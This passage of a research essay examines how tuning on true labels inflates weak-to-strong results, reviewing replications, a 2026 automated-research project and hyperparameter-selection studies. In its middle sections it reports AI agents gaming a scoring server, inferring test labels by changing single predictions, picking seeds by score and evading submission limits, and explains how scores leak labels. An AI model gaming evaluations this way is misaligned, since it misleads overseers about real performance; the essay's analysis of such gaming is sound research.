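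Model size is a less convincing explanation for the other methods' poor results, because there is little evidence that they work on larger models either. EleutherAI used true labels to check the probes' settings, comparing the probes' ROC AUC with that of the weak labels as it varied the number of neighbors, the penalty and the layer that supplied the activations. No combination looked clearly better than the one already in use. With more than 50 neighbors, results seemed to improve on a few datasets but got worse on most, so choosing settings separately for each dataset might have helped.

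The filters are more likely to have been poorly tuned. The team aimed to remove 10% of the data regardless of the supervisor's error rate, though a supervisor that is wrong on 30% of examples presumably needs a different filter from one that is wrong on 5%. One filtering algorithm removed more than 10% in its first step on seven datasets. The post has no comparison of different percentages.

None of these results measures the oracle advantage. EleutherAI has results for students stopped with weak labels but not for the same students stopped with true labels, so its replication can't show how much PGR was lost by using weak labels. PGR could be positive on every dataset whether the loss was 2 points or 20. A low PGR doesn't prove that tuning was poor either, since even the manually tuned baselines in Wen and colleagues' project mostly reached only about 0.2.

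### Later replications

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is a larger replication that reuses EleutherAI's code and both of its learning rates with newer models. Four small models each supervise three larger ones on 15 datasets. The researchers kept the confidence loss and trained for 3 epochs, which they considered long enough because the training and validation losses had stabilized. If the validation labels were weak, choosing the training length this way is a form of weak-label tuning. Averaged over the 12 pairs, the students beat their supervisors across the datasets and stayed below their ceilings.

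They also divided the test questions according to whether the supervisor was right and whether a copy of the larger model trained on true labels was right. Averaging their figures over the 12 pairs gives:

| Supervisor | Larger model trained on true labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% |

The second row matters most for tuning. It covers questions that the supervisor got wrong but the larger model could have answered correctly. Students got 72% of these right when the questions were new, but only 56% when they had trained on them. The 16-point difference is probably memorization. Held-out weak labels can be used to detect it, but not the supervisor's errors that students repeated on the other 28% of new questions. Some of those repeated errors are noise, since training on a different random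 half of the data changed about 10% of a model's predictions.

True labels did influence which results the researchers kept. They removed three supervisors because training on those supervisors' labels made the students worse on some tasks. They also dropped HellaSwag, where accuracy was often below 60%. The published average therefore describes supervisors that had already proved good enough, a selection no one could have made without true labels.

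The removed students may still have had positive PGRs, because the researchers measured gain from the student's own starting point instead of from the supervisor's accuracy. A student that starts at 80% accuracy and falls to 75% after training on labels from a 70%-accurate supervisor still has a positive PGR. A positive PGR on all 21 of EleutherAI's datasets therefore doesn't rule out that training made some students less accurate.

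In the text-generation experiments of *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), which combines several weak supervisors, the researchers tuned the ceiling's hyperparameters on a validation set and used the same ones for the student, reasoning that true labels wouldn't be available for training it. This avoids choosing settings by the student's true accuracy, but a future supervisor without true labels couldn't do it, because training a ceiling on the task requires them. It's also unclear whether this raises or lowers PGR, since the settings are suited to the task but not necessarily to weak labels.

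### OpenAI's released code

Replications have also started from the code Burns and colleagues released, despite their warning that it is not well tested. Its fixed defaults reflect some experience. According to a comment in the code, turning off dropout seems to help in one-epoch runs.

The default test size also matters, because the original script used 200 questions, while the newer one allows up to 10,000. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 200 questions is about 3 points, or 15 percentage points of PGR when the gap is 20 points. Someone who ran the original script once, unchanged, would have had little chance of seeing the effect of a better stopping point.

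The instructions show expected results for two language datasets as plots. For the image experiment they give numbers:

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR from the code | PGR in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20 epochs | 56.6% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 67% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8, 5 epochs | 56.6% | 66.6% | 74.0% | 57% | 42% |

The code and the paper use the same epoch counts, but their PGRs differ by about 9 points for one student and 15 for the other. With 10,000 test images, sampling error could explain much of the first difference but not the second. Other differences between the two versions of the experiment can apparently change PGR as much as oracle stopping did on the language tasks, so comparing a published PGR tuned with true labels to another team's PGR tuned without them is a poor way to estimate the oracle advantage. Both PGRs need to come from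 the same code, with the same supervisor and ceiling.

The image code records enough to compare stopping points chosen with and without true labels. After every epoch, it logs the student's true accuracy on the test images and its agreement with the supervisor's labels on the same images. A researcher could pick the best epoch by each measure and calculate the difference in true accuracy between the two epochs, without further training. The code's instructions list only the accuracy at the end of training.

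## A 2026 search scored on true labels

Replications that avoid true labels have mostly adjusted only a stopping point. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues instead let AI agents invent entire weak-to-strong methods and told them the PGR of every attempt. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. Since true labels helped select the whole method, its oracle advantage could be much larger than one from choosing a stopping point.

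### The task and the scoring server

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The training data and part of the test data came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets. The rest of the test data came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check whether students could handle unfamiliar examples.

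Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents did the research. Each had an isolated workspace, but they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents then chose their own ideas, wrote the code and trained the students. The search took five days and cost about $18,000.

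The researchers removed the true labels for both the training and test data from the workspaces. To score a student, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server outside the workspace, which checked them against the true labels and returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked.

### What guided the human tuning

The two researchers spent seven days on their four methods:

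- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the weak labels that the supervisor was confident in
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own answers before any finetuning
- critic training, where the strong model learns to write critiques that help the supervisor judge the replies

Wen and colleagues measured the resulting PGRs on the test data, but they don't say what the two researchers looked at when choosing settings. Anthropic's news article about the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), doesn't say either. The two researchers may have used true labels, weak labels or both.

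If the researchers tuned the human baseline on true labels, both its 0.23 and the agents' 0.97 are oracle-tuned scores, and the 0.74 difference comes from better methods, more attempts and luck. If they tuned it on weak labels, part of the difference comes from the agents' access to better information. That part is probably small for the simpler methods. Adding the 15 points that naive finetuning gained from oracle stopping in Burns and colleagues' experiments would still leave the human baseline below 0.4.

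The agents also did more searching. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result also depended heavily on how the search was organized. Without assigned starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached almost triple the human baseline, which means a PGR a little below 0.7. The difference between 0.97 and 0.23 therefore doesn't measure the value of true labels.

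### How scores reveal labels

The agents never received the true labels, but each PGR gave them some information about those labels. If the supervisor's and ceiling's scores stay fixed, PGR rises by the same amount for each additional correct answer. On a 1,000-question test where those scores are 20 percentage points apart, the gap is 200 answers, so one more correct answer adds 0.005. An agent can change a single prediction and submit again. If PGR rises by 0.005, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was right.

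Wen and colleagues found that some agents picked the five test questions they were least sure about and worked out the labels from the server's scores. Correcting five answers would add at most 0.025 to PGR in the example, so this alone couldn't produce a score near 1.

Ordinary comparisons between methods also reveal information about the labels, though much less efficiently. Suppose two students give different answers to 100 of the 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the first gets 10 more right overall. Then the first was right on 55 of those 100 questions and the second on 45. An agent that keeps the first student has used information about 100 labels without learning any one of them. A score out of 1,000 gives at most about 10 bits of information, and 1,000 yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, so a few hundred carefully designed submissions could in principle reveal the entire answer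 key.

The agents learned some things about the task this way, such as which kinds of weak labels are worth discarding. This knowledge should also help on new chat data, but it belongs in the oracle advantage because a supervisor without true labels couldn't have obtained it. The agents also learned things about these particular test questions that are useless anywhere else. Both kinds of knowledge raise the reported PGR, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

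Other work on AI research agents treats this as a general problem. *AIRA_2* (2026), which studies agents in machine learning competitions, argues that using the same validation set to guide a search and to pick the winner inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) compares the score that agents optimize to the loss on training data, which would make 0.97 a training score.

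*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked on the same problem involving recordings of Quran recitation. One reached the best possible score, partly by memorizing the examples it was scored on. When the researchers told the agents that there was also a held-out set, the memorizing stopped and the apparently decisive difference between their scores disappeared.

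### Random seeds and submission limits

Some of Wen and colleagues' agents chose random seeds by their scores in each generation of students. Choosing a seed doesn't produce an idea that could work on another task. Because training runs vary, the chosen student may be better on new questions than those trained with other seeds, but finding it took true labels. It may also just have been lucky on this test. Both effects can build up over generations.

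The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 students with different seeds, discards the most extreme predictions for each question and averages the rest. This needs no true labels, as long as nobody chose the set of 16 by its score.

Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Making fewer attempts also reduces the effect of luck on the scores only slowly.

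Anthropic reports detecting and disqualifying entries that gamed the scoring. But its examples are shortcuts on math and coding tasks, and it doesn't say whether it also disqualified entries for picking seeds. Wen and colleagues don't report how the 0.97 method performs with new seeds, though running that test would be an easy way to find out how much the choice of seeds mattered.

### The settings inside the new methods

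Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. None needs true labels to run, but each has hyperparameters that had to be chosen.

| Method | PGR | What it does | Some of its settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Finds a pattern in the strong model's activations that may indicate the better reply, favors weak labels that match it, then refines the student by trial and error | 16 seeds, 15% of predictions trimmed at each end |
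| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates where weak labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences | Choice of prompts, 2 rounds of correction |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps weak labels that agree with those of similar examples and meet three other criteria | Best 50% kept, weights for the criteria |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the most confident weak labels first, then on all of them | Top half first, 2 epochs then 3, learning rate halved |
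| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels of examples that the student learned little from | Bottom 40% softened |

The method that scored 0.97 doesn't appear to be among these five. The researchers don't publish results for the five with other settings, so readers can't tell whether keeping 60% of the labels instead of 50% would lower PGR by one point or thirty. They say the agents usually removed parts of a method to see which ones mattered. If the agents judged this by PGR, true labels also influenced which parts they kept.

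The evolution strategy includes a measure of quality that uses no labels at all, true or weak. It rewards a student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two replies swap places:

fitness = average of (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and p′ is its probability that reply B is better when B comes first. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the student is fairly consistent, and the fitness for this example is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If p and p′ are both 0.9, the student favors whichever reply comes first, and the fitness falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

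Choosing a learning rate or stopping point by this measure wouldn't directly reward a student for copying its supervisor's errors, as choosing by agreement with weak labels does. But a student that is confidently and consistently wrong still gets a perfect score. The agents used the measure to adjust a student's weights, and Wen and colleagues don't report testing it as a way to choose settings.

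### Tests on other tasks and a larger model

The server used test data from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 to calculate the scores that guided the search, so the search could overfit to these data even though students never trained on similar examples. The scores can show that a student performs well on unfamiliar chat data, but they can't rule out that a high score was due to luck.

A better check was to move two of the agents' methods to new tasks. One task was to judge whether answers to math problems were correct, and the other was to judge whether computer programs were correct. The researchers allowed hyperparameter tuning on the new tasks but no changes to the methods themselves. Anthropic gives the results:

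| Method | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The method that scored 0.97 on chat also recovered 94% of the gap on math, which would be very unlikely if its chat score were mostly luck. The coding result is weaker but still double the human baseline, compared with more than four times the baseline on chat. The second method failed on coding because it relies on the strong model's answers before finetuning, which are much worse for code than for math.

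The math result needs some caution. Wen and colleagues had kept math and coding out of the search because agents found ways to solve both without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge. On math, for example, the most common answer to a problem is often right. These shortcuts also worked on the harder, unfamiliar test problems, so the usual check for overfitting didn't detect them. A method developed on chat data wouldn't be designed to pick the most common answer, but it might still benefit from how often that answer is right, especially after tuning.

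The tuning may also have used true labels. Wen and colleagues don't say how they chose the hyperparameters for math and coding. If they chose them by PGR, the scores of 0.94 and 0.47 show that the methods work on other tasks when true labels are available for tuning, but not whether they work for a supervisor who has none.

In the last test, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's news article calls the method the agents' most effective, while the technical account calls it one of the top ideas and identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The technical account is more specific and probably right. If so, the 0.97 method has never been tested in production.

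Wen and colleagues think EM posterior failed on the production data because the strong model's own preferences, which the method uses to correct weak labels, gave too weak a signal to correct much. They had asked the model only for a single-letter choice between two replies, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

This trial can't show how much the method depends on true labels either. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, and the researchers don't report a supervisor's score or a ceiling, so the 0.5 points can't be converted to PGR. They also mention a "best configuration", so they tried more than one and had some score to choose by.

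| Test | Could luck on the chat test explain it? | Could fit to the chat data explain it? | Did tuning avoid true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, including unfamiliar data | Partly | Partly | No |
| Math and coding | No | No | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No gain to explain | No gain to explain | Not stated |

None of these tests changes only the tuning rule, so none measures the oracle advantage. The fall from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on coding, for instance, could come from a harder task, a method that suits chat better, or a chat score that was high partly by luck.

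### Criticism and a follow-up study

Press coverage concentrated on the production trial. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said in its headline that the results had "vanished in production", and noted that the agents tend to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets. Anthropic had said much the same in its own article, but also argued that the failure might come from the limits of an early trial that tested a single idea with simple scoring. Both explanations are possible, and one null result, from a different method than the winner, is weak evidence for either over the other.

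In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection. They use the project as an example of agents optimizing a measure that humans designed. They argue that people still have to judge whether agents are improving what the measure stands for or just the measure, and that human judgment on such questions is often unreliable. This is a reason to distrust a high PGR, but they don't reanalyze the results or estimate how much of it to discount.

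Two members of the original team changed several rules in their next project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which had agents reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't work out labels by changing one answer at a time. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each problem completely hidden from the agents. When they used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to study further, they called it a validation set and used a separate automated audit as the test.

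On all ten problems, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Search guided by scores can therefore find methods that also work on benchmarks it didn't use. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, as they had effectively done with chat preferences in the earlier project, the result didn't generalize.

Picking lucky results remained the most common way to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its problem. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their best score is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

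The comparison with people is clearer about tuning than the earlier one. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the agents closed 85%. Yet the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so most of the apparent lead came from comparing the agents' selected method with the average of unselected human proposals. The project doesn't involve a weak supervisor, so these results don't measure the oracle advantage in weak-to-strong training.

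### The missing run

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) recommends giving agents one evaluator they can query freely and another they can't use during the search. This would remove most of the luck from Wen and colleagues' result but not the benefit of true labels, because both evaluators measure the same objective. Measuring that benefit would require guiding the tuning with something other than true labels.

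Using the agents' methods and the four human-tuned ones, the experiment could go like this:

1. Pick a new dataset and fix a list of candidate settings for each method, including the settings that the method had on chat.
2. Train students with every setting on the list, using new random seeds.
3. For each method, pick three students: the one with its chat settings, the one that agrees most with held-out weak labels, and the one that is most accurate on a validation set with true labels.
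4. Score these students once, on a separate test.

Subtracting each of the other two students' PGRs from the third's gives the method's oracle advantage over frozen settings and over weak-label tuning. If this advantage were small for naive finetuning and large for overlap density, for example, the agents' lead over the human baseline would shrink without true-label tuning. Nine methods with 20 settings each would need 180 runs. A finetuning run took less than two hours in the original project, so these would take less than 360 hours, plus extra time for methods that train several models or average over seeds.

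How much the agents gained from choosing the method itself is harder to measure. One could repeat the search with a server that returns agreement with weak labels instead of PGR, but agents who can submit anything could get a perfect score by submitting the supervisor's own predictions. Agreement can help choose a stopping point because the training method limits what the student can do, but an open-ended search removes that limit.

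A supervisor would more likely let agents search on several tasks with known answers, freeze the winning method with all its settings, and use it on a task without known answers. Wen and colleagues recommend part of this procedure, which is to search across several datasets and then test on new ones. Their own transfer test was close to this procedure, except that they allowed tuning on the new tasks.

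## Evidence from hyperparameter selection in other machine learning

Weak-to-strong researchers have rarely trained a pool of students, used true labels to pick one and weak labels to pick another, and compared the two. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have run many such comparisons, but mostly with validation data whose flaws differ from those of weak labels.

### Noisy scores and biased scores

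In ordinary machine learning, validation labels are true. The score they give a setting is off only because the validation set is a limited sample. Weak labels add a second error:

score on true validation labels = accuracy + luck

score on weak validation labels = accuracy + bias + luck

A larger validation set reduces the role of luck in choosing hyperparameters, but it does not reduce bias, which arises because the supervisor's errors make agreement with its labels differ from accuracy. A weak supervisor can label any number of questions, so tuning on its labels can produce poor hyperparameters even when luck plays almost no role.

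Bias in the scores can change how the settings rank, because students that copy more errors get a larger bias. If the bias were equal for every setting, such as three extra points on each score, the ranking would stay the same.

Studies that tune on true validation labels therefore measure luck and can't show how much damage bias does.

### Tuning on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made the largest measurement of luck. In each run, they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters, including the random seed. From these 30, they picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy. The inflation is the difference between the two models' test accuracies. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures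 on each of five datasets, training 36,000 models in total.

| Dataset | Test examples, approx. | Average inflation (points) | Range over architectures | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,000 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 740 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 | 41% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,760 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.9 | 20% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 | 13% |
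| RTE (logical entailment) | 510 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.8 | 26% |

The test sizes for CIFAR-10 and MRPC assume the same share of the data as in the other three.

In at least 90% of the runs with no inflation, both rules had picked the same configuration, which helps explain why the figures are so low. If all 30 models had been equally good and their errors independent, chance would have inflated scores by about 4.2 points on RTE and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. In practice, one configuration was often best on both sets, so chance had little effect on which one was selected.

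The researchers also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 newly collected images. The two groups performed about equally well on these images, so the winners on the test set had no real advantage.

Both rules in this experiment are oracle tuning, because both use true labels. The inflation therefore estimates how much to subtract from an oracle advantage measured on the same test set used to choose the student, as Burns and colleagues did. With a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, inflation of 0.1 to 1.8 points of accuracy is about 1 to 9 percentage points of PGR. Inflation of that size could account for their 5-point gain on reward modeling but not for their 15-point gain on language tasks with large gaps. The inflation in their results is probably smaller, since checkpoints from one run are more alike than 30 separately trained models.

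Tuning on test data barely changed the ranking of the eight architectures. The ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and one neighboring pair swapped places on each of the other two. This is mildly reassuring for weak-to-strong papers that tune every method on true labels, as long as each method gets the same number of attempts. Fregonara and colleagues gave every architecture 30 attempts. Jeon and colleagues searched many more settings for their own method than for naive finetuning, so luck could have favored their method if the search used test labels.

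The experiment also used random search, where no attempt depends on an earlier score. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive methods could inflate scores more, so their figures are a poor estimate of how much luck contributed to the Anthropic agents' PGR of 0.97.

### Tuning that ends below the default

A lucky score can also lead someone to choose a worse model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed the records of seven large tuning studies, mostly on tabular data, to measure how often this happens.

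During a search, the configuration with the best validation score so far is the current choice. Overtuning is the amount by which the final choice's test error exceeds the lowest test error of any choice along the way. Relative overtuning divides this amount by the largest improvement in test error over the starting configuration, so that tasks can be compared. Suppose the search starts from a default with a test error of 20%, a choice halfway through has 16%, and the final choice has 17%. The search has lost one of the four percentage points it gained, so relative overtuning is 0.25. If the final choice has an error of 21%, relative overtuning is 1.25, and keeping the default would have been better.

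About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and in 70% it was below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, which means that tuning chose a configuration worse than the default or first one. These percentages cover only runs in which some configuration improved on the starting one by more than 0.001. They leave out the other 38.5% because the overtuning ratio is unstable when the possible improvement is that small.

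The risk of overtuning varied a lot between studies. One had almost none, while in two others more than 15% of runs ended with worse performance than they started with. Schneider and colleagues analyzed the causes in one collection of 14,400 runs and estimated that having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halves the odds of any overtuning. They also estimated that replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over 25 splits, cuts the odds by more than a third. The type of model mattered more. CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, had about five times the odds of overtuning that a penalized linear model had.

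These results all used true validation labels. Someone with only a few hundred true labels can therefore do worse by tuning on them than by keeping a sensible default. For tuning on weak labels, the 10% figure could be too high or too low. Weak labels are plentiful, so chance affects the selection less, but their bias can still lead to hyperparameters that perform worse than the default.

### Validation data that favor the wrong model

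*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of bias in model selection. Biologists often validate a model on familiar molecules or proteins and then use it on unfamiliar ones. The labels are true in both cases, but the validation data may favor a model other than the one that will do best on the unfamiliar ones.

They trained pools of 48 small networks with different learning rates, sizes and amounts of regularization. From each pool they took the network with the lowest validation error and compared its error on the unfamiliar data with that of the pool's best network. Both networks came from the same pool, so the difference is due to the selection and not to what the search included. They repeated this 20 to 30 times per task with new pools.

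| Task | Rank correlation, validation and final error | Selected network's error | Gain over a random pick | Further gain from the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, unfamiliar molecular structures | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| GDSC2, unfamiliar drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.006 | 0.053 |
| Amylase, distant protein variants | 0.01 | 2.58 | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| Hydrophobic Core, fitter protein variants | −0.10 | 22.92 | 0.23 | 2.24 |

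(Errors and gains are medians, after the researchers removed networks that had largely stopped working.)

Selecting networks by validation achieved most of the possible gain from selection on Lipophilicity, but was hardly better than picking at random on Hydrophobic Core. On Hydrophobic Core, the best network consistently had 2.05 times the learning rate of the selected network, four times its width and less regularization. The training and validation data contained only protein variants with below-median fitness, while the final test contained only variants above the median, so validation could not show which networks could extrapolate.

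Extending a search from 8 to 48 attempts improved the result on tasks where the validation ranking carried over, but not on Hydrophobic Core.

Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried to make selection fail by moving the examples that every network found hard out of the GDSC2 validation set and into the final test set. The rank correlation instead rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one trial and 0.71 in another. Hard examples lowered every network's score by a similar amount, a bias that does little to change their ranking. A future task harder than those used for tuning may therefore still have the same best settings.

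This setting only partly matches weak-to-strong training. Hydrophobic Core has correct labels on unrepresentative examples, while weak-to-strong training uses representative examples whose labels are often wrong. The learning-rate error may also go in the opposite direction, since a weak-to-strong student may need a lower rate than weak labels suggest. But in both settings, it seems that a biased score can miss the best learning rate by a factor of two, and that a longer search guided by the same score won't fix the error.

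The researchers had hoped to replace validation with a score computed from a network's internal activity, which needs no validation labels. On most tasks, the score was related to how much worse a network did on new data than in training. But on Amylase, it usually selected networks with nearly all units inactive that made the same prediction for almost every protein. Anyone who selects students by a label-free measure such as confidence or consistency should check for the same failure.

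### Clean and weak validation labels

The most direct comparison of true and weak validation labels predates weak-to-strong generalization. It comes from research on weak supervision, where labels come from cheap sources such as keyword rules instead of a smaller model. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that the standard practice at the time was to assume access to a small set of true labels for early stopping and tuning, because weak labels can differ from the truth in arbitrary ways.

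Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested what happened without that set. They ran five training methods on eight language datasets, all with the same pretrained model, RoBERTa-base. They chose hyperparameters and stopping points in three ways: with true validation labels, with validation labels from the same rules that had labeled the training data, or by drawing five configurations at random. (Two of the methods use validation data during training, so they couldn't run in the third condition.)

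Selecting hyperparameters with true validation labels let all the methods beat the weak labels they had trained on. With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat their training labels, and the selected models were no better than models with random hyperparameters. In weak-to-strong terms, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to around zero.

Weak-to-strong students whose training was stopped early based on weak labels have done better than this, both in Burns and colleagues' experiments and in EleutherAI's replication. One possible reason is that a keyword rule makes errors that are unusually easy to learn. Another is that RoBERTa-base has only about 125 million parameters and has learned less about the tasks before fine-tuning than an 8-billion-parameter student. The result shows the harm biased labels can do, but it is probably too pessimistic as an estimate for current students.

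Zhu and colleagues also found that the benefit of using true labels for tuning mostly leveled off at around 30 examples per class. On most datasets, though, with more than 10 examples per class, training a model directly on them worked better than using them to tune a weakly supervised one.

The main reply is *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the earlier results on the old datasets but argued that those tasks were too easy. On four of the six old datasets, training directly on fewer than 200 true labels matched methods that also used weak labels. On two new tasks, with 31 and 77 classes, matching them took more than 1,000 true labels. This supports using weak labels for training, but it doesn't answer the objection about tuning, because Zhang and colleagues still used true validation labels to decide when to stop training.

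### Selection criteria without true labels

A more encouraging result comes from partial-label learning, in which each training example has several candidate labels and only one is correct. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, review two ways to choose hyperparameters with nothing but candidate labels:

- Covering rate is the share of validation examples where the model's answer is among the candidates.
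- Approximated accuracy also considers the model's confidence. If the candidates are "cat" and "dog" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the example counts as 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 correct.

The review refers to an earlier benchmark for the numbers. In that benchmark, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, had ten crowd workers label each of 50,000 small photographs and allowed them to select several labels per photograph. One version of the dataset combines all ten workers' labels. The other keeps only the largest set from any one worker, and that set often lacks the correct label. They trained 26 algorithms with 20 random configurations each and scored the selected models on a separate test with true labels. Averaging their results over the algorithms gives these accuracies, in percent:

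| Candidates and network | Covering rate | Approximated accuracy | True labels, last checkpoint | True labels, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, ResNet | 69.2 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| All workers, DenseNet | 65.6 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| One worker, ResNet | 67.2 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| One worker, DenseNet | 64.2 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

Tuning by covering rate scored 0.9 to 1.8 points below full oracle tuning. It did about as well as tuning with true labels that were used to evaluate only the last checkpoint, so being able to choose when to stop roughly made up for the imperfect labels. Approximated accuracy did worse, scoring 3.8 to 8.3 points below full oracle tuning, and for one algorithm it selected models that were no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' probabilities were unreliable.

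The 2026 review gives a theorem that covering rate ranks models correctly if wrong candidates appear at random. Human workers' mistakes don't meet that condition, yet covering rate still worked well, likely because the correct answer is usually among the candidates, so a model usually isn't penalized for giving it. In a yes-or-no task, a student is penalized for the correct answer whenever the weak label is wrong. The benchmark has some evidence that this difference matters, since the loss from using covering rate was almost twice as large where the correct label was often missing.

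The size of that loss also depended on the algorithm. With ResNet and one worker's labels, the loss was 0.3 points for ABS-MAE and 5.1 for ALIM, even though ALIM was designed for candidate sets that lack the correct answer. Evidently, a method designed to tolerate label errors in training isn't necessarily easy to tune with labels that contain them.
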